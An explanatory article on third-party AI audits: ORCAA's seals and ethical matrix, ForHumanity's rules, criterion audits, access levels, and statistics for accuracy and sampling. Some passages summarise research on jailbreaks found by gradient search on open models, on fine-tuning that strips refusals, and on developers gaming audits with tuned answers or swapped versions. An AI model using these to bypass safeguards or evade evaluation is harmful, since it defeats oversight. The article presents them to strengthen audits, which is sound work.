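# Third-party audits and labels for AI systems: what they measure, what they leave out, and how auditors can be held to account

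## What is a third-party AI audit, and what did the first ones certify?

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that makes it, by a body that neither built the system nor uses it. The auditor compares what it finds with stated criteria, such as a requirement that a hiring tool select men and women at similar rates. Companies and public agencies use AI to screen job applicants, price insurance and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the people they score usually have no way of checking the result. An outside auditor can do some of that checking for them. The audit may lead to a confidential or public report, a certificate, or a seal for the company's website.

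Third-party AI auditing developed around fairly simple scoring systems and has since spread to large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. One of its pioneers is Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge-fund analyst whose 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* described the harm that scoring systems can do. Her company, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), awarded its first seal in 2018. That year, a group at IBM Research pointed out that such audits left gaps in safety, security and lineage. Lineage is the record of the data, earlier models and versions from which a running system came.

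### Who counts as a third party

The term "third party" comes from product testing. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the first party as generally the supplier of a product, the second party as generally its purchaser or user, and the third party as an independent body with no interest in the dealings between them. When a company tests its own diagnostic software, the assessment is first-party. It is second-party when a hospital tests the software before buying it, and third-party when a laboratory with no stake in the sale tests it.

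Researchers who write about AI disagree over whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as a third party. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues follow the older convention, which defines a third party as an ostensibly independent body hired specifically to do the audit. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, the non-profit that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a contractor of the developer as a second-party auditor and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same distinction but calls the hired auditor "external" rather than "second-party".

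These definitions differ on whether journalists count as third-party auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes them as long as the audited organisation has not hired them, while Raji and colleagues note that reporting and academic research, though important, are not conventionally considered audits. The broad definition at the top of this section includes both paid and unpaid outsiders, so a reader cannot tell from the words "third-party" on a certificate who paid for it.

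Four other terms have distinct meanings. An *evaluation* measures something about a system but need not compare the result with an expectation. In August 2026, for example, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused prompts from a standard safety suite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score was made public. An *audit* compares such measurements with an expectation, as when the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it goes on the market. A *certification* is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard, such as a certifier's statement that a farm meets the federal rules for organic produce. The *label* is the short public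 mark that follows, such as the organic sticker on an apple.

### The Rentlogic audit

O'Neil (2016), in *Auditing Algorithms*, told readers of her blog that her new company, ORCAA, had a web page, a legal filing and no clients. She was still learning the field, and that day she was reading a study that used Oaxaca's decomposition, a statistical method that splits a gap between two groups into a part due to their different attributes and a part due to the different weight those attributes carry for each group. She added that many such tests can detect a problem without showing how to fix it. There was little earlier work to copy. When the Los Angeles Times (2016) asked her that December whether anyone was already auditing algorithms, she named the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but said that even this was "not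 a full-blown audit". MIT Technology Review's *Ethical Tech* reported that ORCAA had six clients by May 2018.

Rentlogic, a New York startup, was an early case. Its algorithm turned the city's records of housing violations into a grade from A to F for each apartment building. Prospective tenants could look up an address to see the building's grade and history. The site covered 1.1 million buildings, according to Inman's *NYC building grading startup Rentlogic raises $2.4M for expansion to other cities* (2018). In Tyler Technologies' *Rentlogic's Data-Powered Ratings for NYC Rentals*, founder Yale Fox explained that the company graphed the data and used a statistical process to set the cut-offs between grades. It also factored in the landlord's responsiveness, so that an owner who dealt with a problem promptly would not lose a grade over it.

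Landlords did not like being graded by Rentlogic, whose data went back seven years, so a building could carry violations from a previous owner or manager. Planetizen's *Landlords recoil property data websites* describes a backlash in which New York's largest real-estate firm pulled all its listings from the site after eight days. Rentlogic therefore had an obvious use for an outside opinion that its grades were fair.

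ORCAA spent four months on the algorithm. It mainly used what O'Neil calls an ethical matrix, a grid that lists the people the algorithm affects down the side and their possible concerns across the top. Rentlogic's matrix had six columns: accuracy, bias, consistency, transparency, fairness and timeliness. ORCAA then coloured each cell by how worried the auditor should be about that trait for that group.

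*Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement for a US Senate forum, explains how to fill in such a grid. The auditor first chooses a use case, because the same code can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The auditor then talks with each group about how the system could fail or succeed for them, and measures their concerns to learn which are real and which need a response first. A group whose members have different worries gets several rows. O'Neil's *Algorithmic Stakeholders* gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where older applicants, veterans and applicants with disabilities each get their own row.

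The table below reconstructs part of a matrix for Rentlogic, with four of its six columns. The owners' concerns about fairness and timeliness reflect landlords' public complaints. The other entries illustrate what each group might raise.

| | Accuracy | Transparency | Fairness | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tenants** | A bad building gets an A because nobody complained to the city | The letter hides which violations lie behind it | Grades flatter buildings whose tenants are afraid to complain | A new problem takes months to reach the grade |
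| **Owners** | A clerical error in the city's records lowers a grade | An owner cannot tell which repairs would raise the grade | An owner has no way to contest a grade | A previous owner's violations still count |
| **Rentlogic** | Wrong grades drive users away | Full disclosure of the method lets owners game it | Landlords withdraw their listings | The city publishes its data late |

Some cells turn out to be minor on inspection. Each Rentlogic listing had a data tab showing the violations behind its letter grade, so the auditor could colour the cell for tenants' possible worry about hidden violations as a low concern.

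The owners' timeliness cell is harder. For any cell, O'Neil asks how important the concern is to the group, how likely it is to go wrong and how bad that would be. Timeliness matters a great deal to a landlord who has just bought and repaired a neglected building. An auditor could estimate the likelihood by counting how many buildings had changed hands in the past seven years, and the severity by regrading those buildings without the violations from before the sale and counting how many letter grades changed. If many did, shortening the seven years would help the new owners, but it would also clear old violations sooner for a landlord who has neglected the same building for a decade, which would hurt the tenants. The matrix shows that conflict but has no procedure for settling it.

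O'Neil calls the cell-by-cell conversation subjective and says that a different choice of stakeholders would probably take it in a different direction. She sees the matrix as a litmus test, a way to make sure that nobody has overlooked an obvious problem. That modest claim is a little at odds with awarding a seal, because two careful auditors could colour the same grid differently, and a person who sees only the seal can't tell which cells were close calls.

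Rentlogic received ORCAA's first seal. According to *This logo is like an "organic" sticker for algorithms*, a press article that ORCAA excerpted on its website, the seal designates an algorithm as accurate, unbiased and fair. ORCAA assessed Rentlogic's method for grading buildings and did not have to inspect the buildings themselves. A tenant who saw the seal next to an A grade still depended on the city's inspectors for everything about the building itself.

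The company also responded to owners' complaints. In October 2018 it set up a council of advisers, including developers and landlords, to discuss how harshly it should grade problems from bedbugs to dangerous construction, according to The Real Deal's *Rentlogic adds advisory board to weigh in on landlord ratings* (2018). Brick Underground's *A startup that rates apartment buildings drew the ire of landlords* reported that the company tried out an appeal process, in which an owner could hire a third-party inspector to walk through the building under Rentlogic's directions and determine a new grade.

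Rentlogic was probably not typical of the systems that needed auditing. O'Neil said in AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions* that her clients tended to have good and thoughtful algorithms, and that the makers of the really destructive ones would never hire her. At the time of that interview, Rentlogic was also the only client whose audit had public documentation, and nothing in the contract obliged the company to release it. Because ORCAA worked under contract, it was a second party by the stricter test in *Addressing the regulatory gap*, though it was a third party by the convention that Raji and colleagues describe. O'Neil called the conflict of interest in paid certification "hard".

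### ForHumanity's rulebook

ORCAA relied on conversations with stakeholders, while Ryan Carrier, who led the non-profit ForHumanity, wanted rules with yes-or-no answers. ForHumanity proposed to do for AI what accounting standards do for company finances. *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation* (Carrier, 2019) laid out a plan for audits in five areas: ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity.

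ForHumanity planned to write only binary rules, which a company would either meet or not, and to leave out of the audit any question it could not put in that form. The staff would try to break grey areas into smaller yes-or-no questions, or else write a rule requiring disclosure, since a company has either disclosed something or it hasn't. The head of each area would hold online office hours for two hours every day, look for consensus among those who attended, and record dissent. ForHumanity's board would then decide each quarter which rules to adopt.

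A company that passed could license the SAFEAI logo for itself or its products. One that fell short would get time to fix the problems, after which ForHumanity would publish the failure. ORCAA had no such sanction and could not require clients to publish even good results.

A binary rule could require Rentlogic to state how many years of violations it counts, but it could hardly determine whether seven is the right number. That is roughly O'Neil's objection to checklists, and ORCAA still lists among its principles that no universal auditing checklist can exist because context matters too much. But she told AlgorithmWatch that legislators should spell out, for each law, what it means for an algorithm to comply, including an explicit description of what it means for a hiring algorithm not to be racist. Unlike Carrier's rules, which were meant to apply across industries, hers would each cover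 one law and one use.

### What the IBM researchers found missing

IBM's observation rests entirely on these two projects. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) proposed that suppliers of AI services publish a standard declaration about their own products. In a survey of related work, they noted some "budding activity" in auditing and labelling algorithms, citing one web page by O'Neil and one by Carrier. They listed the same six traits that headed the Rentlogic matrix and added that "this audit does not cover several aspects of safety, security, and lineage".

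They defined safety as minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk, in the statistical sense, is the average loss from a system's errors, which a developer can estimate by testing on data held back from training. Epistemic uncertainty is what such a test cannot reveal, chiefly an unknown mismatch between the data the system trained on and the data it ideally should have trained on. For example, a system can score well on last year's cases but fail on this year's because conditions have changed, a problem known as dataset shift.

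Arnold and colleagues also treat bias as a mismatch between actual and desired data. If a company's past hiring decisions were prejudiced, a model that learned from them accurately still learned from the wrong data, because the desired data would show fair decisions. Explainability belongs under the same heading, because someone who can interpret a model may spot a quirk from the training data before it does damage.

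Security concerns deliberate attacks. An attacker might change the system's answer by altering an input too slightly for a human to notice. Attackers could also poison the training data, or steal information about the data and the model from how the service responds to different inputs. Lineage is the maintained record of datasets, models and test results, detailed enough for an outsider to establish which version was running on a given day.

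The first audits addressed all three subjects to some extent, so the phrase "several aspects" is accurate, and the gap was more in depth than in subject. Bias and fairness were two of ORCAA's six traits, and IBM's definition of safety includes both. Transparency overlaps with explainability. MIT Technology Review described ORCAA's audits as covering the training data and the people who had programmed the software, which partly addresses lineage. Cybersecurity was one of Carrier's five areas, at least on paper.

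Auditing a system for accuracy, bias, consistency, transparency, fairness and timeliness does not require checking its security or recording which version produced a result. Both could matter even for a building grade. A landlord might feed false information into the records, or a tenant who signed a lease because of an A might later want to know which version of the cut-offs produced it. Safety has also come to mean more than it did in 2018. For large general-purpose models, it now includes harm from what the system can do. A chatbot that helped every user equally well to make a weapon would pass any fairness test.

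### Who audits now

Specialist firms such as ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI still audit AI systems, and large consultancies and accountancies such as Deloitte and Accenture sell related services. *AI auditing* (2024) lists all of these and describes ORCAA's work as mainly measuring bias and assessing legal compliance, so the emphasis had changed little in six years.

Non-profit organisations and government bodies have begun testing the larger models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies and helps set standards for them (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute was not exactly trying to be the auditor, apart from some pilot projects. The Gemini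 test was one of those pilots. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with Google, using its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. For full audits of such companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

ORCAA still offers audits built on the ethical matrix. It also does the yearly bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring tools, helps makers of health software with federal reporting rules, and designs what O'Neil calls cockpits, sets of gauges that warn the operator when a running system goes outside its limits. In SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, a 2026 podcast interview, O'Neil said that her private clients had disappeared after the 2024 US election, because companies usually came to her out of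 fear of regulators and lawsuits. Much of the firm's work is now for law firms and state attorneys general.

O'Neil has also founded a non-profit, OCEAN, to do the statistics for people who say an algorithm has harmed them and could not afford her fees. One person can rarely prove that they were rejected for a job because a hiring system was biased, since the employer might have had a valid reason to turn them down. The bias is much easier to show with data on every applicant. O'Neil advises lawyers in these cases to request that data from the companies, which would never have hired her to examine it.

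## What happens during an audit, and what does the auditor get to see?

An auditor working for a company usually can't force it to hand over data and sees only what it has agreed to share. This limits what the audit can conclude, however carefully the auditor works. By contrast, the lawyers whom O'Neil advises can ask a court to make a company hand over its data.

### A criterion audit from start to finish

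*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out a complete procedure called a criterion audit. All six authors worked at BABL AI, which sells audits, and they had already used the procedure for New York City's bias-audit law. They borrowed from financial auditing, where an accountant checks whether a company's accounts follow published rules but does not write the accounts. In a criterion audit, someone first breaks a law or standard down into conditions clear enough for an auditor to say whether an AI system meets each one. The auditor then checks the system against those conditions. The conditions and at least part of the result must be public.

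O'Neil's *Auditing as Policy* (2023) describes a hypothetical hiring tool that gives each applicant a "fit score" from 1 to 100 and sorts applicants into low, medium and high tiers. Hiring managers then choose whom to interview. The auditor first scopes the tool, using a questionnaire or interviews with the employer's staff to learn what data goes in and what managers do with the tiers. A tool that only sorts applicants needs different tests from one that rejects everyone in the low tier.

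The criteria come next. For New York's law, Lam and colleagues wrote eight about measuring differences between groups, three about governance and three about risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the measurement, but they added the other six because a calculation is hard to trust if nobody at the company is responsible for bias or has thought about where it might arise. Some of the requirements are quite demanding. For example, the company has to justify which outcome it counts as a success for the applicant, since a tool may look fair when the outcome is getting an interview and unfair when it is getting a job offer. The person responsible for bias must also have enough influence to change the product.

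The company then submits its evidence, such as test results, policies and the charter of its AI risk committee. The auditor asks for more where the evidence is insufficient, and forms a first opinion on each criterion. After forming these opinions, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by examining official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.

A finding in one part of the audit can change how another part should be done. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring system that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the bias figures, because a measure that ignores page order could miss the main source of unfairness.

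Before giving a final opinion, the auditor must decide whether there is enough suitable evidence and whether any errors in it are large enough to matter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares an audit to a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the hiring tool complies, and rejects it only if the evidence would be very unlikely for a compliant tool. With a false-positive rate of 5%, up to one compliant tool in twenty would fail by chance. The presumption also determines who has the burden of proof. If the employer has records for only 40 applicants, even a large gap between men and women may not be enough to overturn a presumption of compliance. If the auditor instead presumes that the tool doesn't comply, the employer would have too little data to pass.

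The audit ends with a published report and a certificate showing whether the system passed. The report should include the result for each criterion, what the auditor left out of scope and how much assurance the work provides. The company may read it before publication, but only to correct factual errors and material omissions.

Auditors word their opinions cautiously. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an outside opinion on its own controls in its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). SOC 2 is a standard kind of report on how an organisation protects information. The opinion applies only "in all material respects". The auditor also warns that people make mistakes or get around controls, and that adequate controls may become inadequate when conditions change.

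Lam and colleagues recommend what they call indirect verification, in which the company tests the hiring tool and the auditor checks the company's work without having to run the tool. In a direct assessment, the auditor does the testing. They prefer indirect verification partly because it is cheaper for a company with many algorithms and its own audit team, and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be impartial enough to judge them. But they concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

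In 2022 the accounting firm EY checked the figures that Meta publishes on how it enforces its content rules. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* (2022), EY assessed the company's internal controls against COSO, a framework that Meta also uses for its financial reporting, and Meta supplied the data and documents. This kind of indirect verification can establish that Meta counted what it said it was counting, but it can't answer the more important question of whether the content rules were any good.

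### ORCAA's gauges and redlines

ORCAA can start an audit without an existing standard. In *Auditing as Policy*, O'Neil begins with a list of sentences of the form "it would be a problem if this group had a worse result on that outcome", then turns each one into a measurement. For gender bias in the hiring tool, the auditor could compare the average scores of women and men, their shares in each tier, or the proportions who get interviews. These measures can give different results. If the cut-off for the high tier falls between the two average scores, far fewer women than men may reach it, even if the averages are only two points apart.

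The last step is to set limits and decide what happens when the system crosses them. O'Neil calls these limits redlines, after the marks on an aircraft gauge. In ORCAA's slides for *Algorithm Audits* (2025), some readings call for a warning and others for intervention, and targets can change over time. These gauges are meant to keep working after the auditor has left, unlike a criterion audit, which gives a verdict on a certain date. The drawback is that the company usually reads the gauges itself.

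O'Neil says the method works pretty well for something narrow like a hiring tool, but that nobody can audit ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed comprehensively. For such systems, she advises picking specific harms to specific people, such as eating disorders among teenagers on social media, and dealing with them one at a time. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article she co-wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review, similarly recommends auditing language models by use case, starting where the stakes are highest.

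A badly chosen measure can create a false sense of security, which Frazier and O'Neil discuss in the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026). O'Neil has cited Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice as a good example of her framework. The harm was that Meta's system showed housing adverts unequally by race and sex. The measurement compared the people eligible to see an advert with those who saw it. It used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the share of one audience that would have to change to match the other. If women made up half of the eligible audience and 40% of the actual audience, the distance would be 0.1. The targets tightened over time, and an independent monitor checked them.

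*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta could meet these targets without helping the people they were supposed to protect. The settlement counted impressions, so showing an advert to one woman five times counted the same as showing it to five women. It also allowed Meta to close a gap by showing the advert to fewer men, and to apply the fix only to small advertisers. In experiments with real adverts, Meta's system reduced the disparity but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people. Access to housing adverts could therefore get worse even if the monitor's readings were accurate. The researchers' own method reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less.

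### What each kind of access can establish

The most limited audits rely on documents alone. Documents show what a company says it does and whether it has a policy or a responsible committee. They can also reveal contradictions, such as a bias test that predates the current version of the hiring tool. But a well-written policy is weak evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

With black-box access, the auditor can send the tool two applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex and compare the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least this level of access. The evidence comes from the system itself, so the developer can't easily blame a difference in scores on something else. An auditor can also test hypothetical cases and repeat a test after the developer retrains the model. The method can't show what the developers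 intended or whether they followed good practice.

It also can't prove that a failure never happens. If 3,000 randomly chosen queries produce no failures, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand. A system that answers a million such queries a day could still fail nearly a thousand times a day. An attacker looking for failures would find them much faster than an auditor sending random queries.

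An auditor can use the company's logs and other records to learn what happened to real people, including which applicants managers interviewed after seeing the scores. Querying the tool wouldn't reveal this. ORCAA offers bias testing on live or test data, and can estimate applicants' sex and race if the client doesn't have that information. But the auditor is relying on the company's records, which may omit applicants who gave up halfway through an online form and don't include cases the tool hasn't encountered.

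Auditors can use staff interviews and internal records to learn why a system works as it does. An engineer might explain that the team dropped a test because of a deadline, and the auditor might confirm this in the project's emails. These sources are the best evidence of what a company knew and when. They are weaker evidence of the system's results, because a team can follow every procedure and still build a tool that treats people badly. Staff may also not know about a problem or not want to mention it.

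Access to model internals lets the auditor examine the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and the activations (the values it computes while processing an input). The auditor may also be able to retrain the model. Developers of large models have been more reluctant to give this access than any other kind, and researchers disagree about how much of it an audit needs.

### The case against black-box audits

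*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries will miss problems that better access would reveal. A large model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model has learned to refuse or because a filter blocked the answer. In the second case, the model would still be dangerous if someone stole it and ran it without the filter.

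Internal access makes the search for failures much more efficient. An auditor who can compute gradients knows how each small change to an input would affect the output, and can use this to search for a failure instead of trying changes at random. This works best on images, because text can't change by tiny amounts, but it has produced strong attacks on language models too. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, came from running such a search on open models and reusing the results. Many of these attacks look like gibberish, so a person writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of them.

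Retraining can uncover abilities that a model has but normally doesn't show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have found that further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. Auditors who may only ask the model questions see it refuse, whereas retraining it would also show them what it could do if somebody removed the refusals.

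Casper and colleagues also use the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers when a user mentions being liberal or conservative. By asking questions, the auditor can collect examples in which the answers don't differ. With internal access, the auditor could also check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's activations. If they can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect and that, when they wrote, nobody had worked out how to analyse a whole large model thoroughly.

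"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also argues for outside-the-box access, meaning access to code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can spend time on what it hasn't. Training data matters because some problems start there. Researchers who examined several widely used public datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

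The two papers on access disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as a minimum and accepts that auditors often need more. It objects to demanding access to the whole development process every time, because an audit that depends on the inner details of one system is hard to repeat on another. With queries and complete logs, an auditor could probably answer the main question about the hiring tool, which is whether similar men and women get similar results. An auditor couldn't use them to find out what a large model could do after someone had removed its safeguards.

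Access has improved somewhat since 2024, when Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels that grade confidence in an audit. AL1 is black-box access with basic information. At AL2, evaluators can also do some retraining of the model and see the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. AL3 adds full internal access and comprehensive documentation. In January 2026, the best access companies had given was around AL2. None appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, or to have given outside evaluators longer than 20 business days, the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for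 general-purpose AI.

### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. A model's weights and training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a competitor with a copy could skip most of the work. Logs and training data may contain personal information, which European law restricts even for regulators. Criminals could also get hold of a stolen model and remove its safeguards. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They add that companies also have a less respectable reason to limit access, since a thorough audit might reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose them to lawsuits.

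Giving outsiders access to an AI model has led to at least one leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes the case. RUSI drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and Google supported the project.

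Hurel and colleagues built a matrix that rates eight kinds of access against seven security risks and the risk that someone uses the model to cause harm. A high rating means the access would be a main route for the attack, a medium rating means it would make the attack noticeably easier, and a low rating means it would contribute little. The table below shows part of the matrix. A dash means the risk does not apply.

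| What the auditor can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Send queries and see outputs** | Medium | – | High | Low |
| **Read the model's internals** | High | – | Medium | High |
| **Change the model's internals** | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| **See the training data** | – | Medium | Low | High |
| **See test data and results** | – | Low | Medium | High |

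Even queries carry a medium risk of theft, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model. But anyone with an account can already query a released model, so an auditor adds little to that risk. The auditor's access matters more for unreleased models, or for versions without the usual safeguards. Test results also need protection, because a leaked list of a model's known weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker.

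The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Most of the incidents they cite did not involve auditors. In one, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, the developer can keep the weights in a secure environment that blocks exports. The developer and auditor can also work together to screen the staff involved and log each session. Accounts should expire automatically when the audit ends. Contracts can require an auditor to destroy data and report breaches, and can protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits. Hurel and colleagues don't say how much access is enough for an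 audit, which is what auditors and developers mostly argue about.

Casper and colleagues had proposed similar arrangements. An auditor could test the weights through a remote interface without being able to copy them. The auditor could also develop tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them for the developer to run on the real one. For full access, auditors could work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. The remote option is difficult because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Someone would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe.

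For simpler systems, the main worry is often personal data. ORCAA says it never sees identifying information about applicants in its bias tests, and the client never sees ORCAA's guesses about any individual's race or sex. This protects applicants, but the lack of names makes it harder for an auditor to check that a record matches a real person.

### When the company chooses what the auditor sees

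A company can mislead an auditor without forging anything. It might supply data from a good quarter, leave out the jobs for which its hiring tool performs worst, or present a version with different settings from the one customers use. Some of this happens by accident, for instance when the test copy is a few updates ahead of the live one. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

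The risk is greatest in indirect verification, where the company runs the tests and selects the documents. Lam and colleagues make auditors responsible for judging whether a company is trying to deceive them or game the audit. Watching staff repeat a calculation helps catch arithmetic errors and invented results, but not a biased selection of data, because the same file will give the same answer every time.

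Random sampling is a better check on the file, provided the auditor samples from the live system's own logs, because a sample from the employer's file can't reveal decisions missing from it. Suppose 2% of the hiring tool's decisions are missing from the file the employer supplied. If the auditor picks 150 decisions at random from the logs and looks for each one in the file, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. The auditor can then ask what the missing cases have in common.

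Live logs can also help show whether the auditor has the right system. The auditor runs past applications from the logs through the audit copy and compares the new scores with the ones applicants received. Many mismatches would suggest a different version or different settings. This comparison is not technical proof that the audit copy and the live system are the same model, and it works poorly for chatbots, which may answer the same question differently each time.

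An unannounced test avoids the company's preparations for the official audit. The auditor submits test cases through the same channel as ordinary users and compares the results with those from the official audit. A clear difference would need explaining. The company should agree to such tests in advance without knowing when they will happen or what they will contain, much as a restaurant accepts surprise health inspections.

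Some of RUSI's security controls make this kind of surprise harder. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their query patterns, which would help detect theft but also show the developer what the auditor is testing. To reduce this conflict, an audit contract could require that the logs go to a security team with no part in training the model, and let the auditor reserve some test questions for use through an ordinary customer account.

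## How do auditors measure accuracy, consistency and timeliness?

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. To measure it, an auditor needs access to the right system, a fair sample of its cases, and a correct answer for each case from a source other than the system. This is fairly easy for face recognition, because the auditor can use photographs from files that record who each person is. It is much harder for hiring, because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. An accuracy figure for a hiring tool therefore usually covers only the people it let through.

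### Error rates and sampling error

Suppose a bank's software screens 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would catch no fraud. A better program catches 80 of the frauds, misses 20 and wrongly flags 200 honest payments. It makes 220 mistakes, so its accuracy is lower, at 97.8%.

Auditors avoid this trap by reporting two error rates. A false positive is a case the system flags wrongly, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but didn't. The better program has a false-negative rate of 20% (20 of the 100 frauds) and a false-positive rate of about 2% (200 of the 9,900 honest payments). Honest payments are so common that even a 2% error rate produces 200 of the program's 280 flags, so most customers whose payments it stops have done nothing wrong.

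Many systems produce a score and classify a case as positive if the score is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. A developer can therefore make either rate look good by moving the threshold, so the auditor should report both rates at the threshold customers use.

Any rate measured on a sample also depends partly on which cases were drawn. If a system gets 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases right, the auditor can estimate the margin of error as 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) and report an accuracy of 90% plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points. If the auditor repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

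Suppose 50 of those cases involve applicants over 60, and the system gets 45 of them right. That is also 90%, but the range runs from about 79% to 96%. (This is a Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simple formula for so few cases.) The auditor has found no sign that the tool works worse for older applicants, but a tool that was ten points worse for them could easily produce the same result. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases, which a small employer may not have.

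The margin of error accounts only for chance in which test questions were picked, not for mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 95%.

### Does the tool measure anything real?

An accurate tool can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the extent to which a tool measures what its makers say it measures. For a hiring tool, the auditor also has to ask whether the quality it is meant to measure matters for the job.

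An auditor might test software that rates applicants' trustworthiness from a video of their faces by comparing its ratings with those of human viewers. A 90% match would show that the software reproduces the viewers' impressions, but not whether anyone can read trustworthiness from a face. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) point out in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that claims of this kind have largely failed to show scientific validity. They argue that checking whether a hiring tool works "as intended" is of little use if the intention rests on a false claim.

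Sloane and colleagues propose that auditors write down the assumption that must be true for each tool's scores to be useful, and where that assumption came from. Codility gives programmers coding exercises, on the assumption that people who do well in them have the skills for the job. Humantic builds a personality profile from an applicant's résumé, LinkedIn page and Twitter account, on the assumption that personality predicts who will fit the job. Codility's assumption seems much easier to defend, because the exercises resemble the work.

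The evidence for personality testing in hiring has long been weak. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1965 review that found little evidence that such tests predict performance, and several later surveys that agreed. Psychologists became more accepting of the tests in the 1990s, though this was controversial. Several automated tools use a personality test called DiSC, whose publisher warns against using it to screen job applicants.

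A crude check is sometimes enough to reveal inaccuracy. The journalist Hilke Schellmann, one of Rhea's co-authors, tested automated phone-interview software by speaking only German or Chinese to it, and it still gave her a score for English competency.

A more thorough check compares the tool's scores with later outcomes. An employer could record the scores without showing them to managers, hire as usual, and a year later compare the scores with the new employees' performance. Few audits go this far. Comparing selection rates between groups can't replace this check, because a tool that gave every applicant a random number would probably select men and women at similar rates.

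### NIST's face-recognition tests

Unlike most AI products, face recognition has a standing test run by an outside body. Developers send their algorithms to the standards agency NIST, which runs them on its own photographs. NIST said in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) that it would update the report continuously as it evaluated new algorithms and added datasets. The tests continue today as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. According to Neurotechnology, a company that takes part, developers can submit new algorithms for the one-to-one test every three months.

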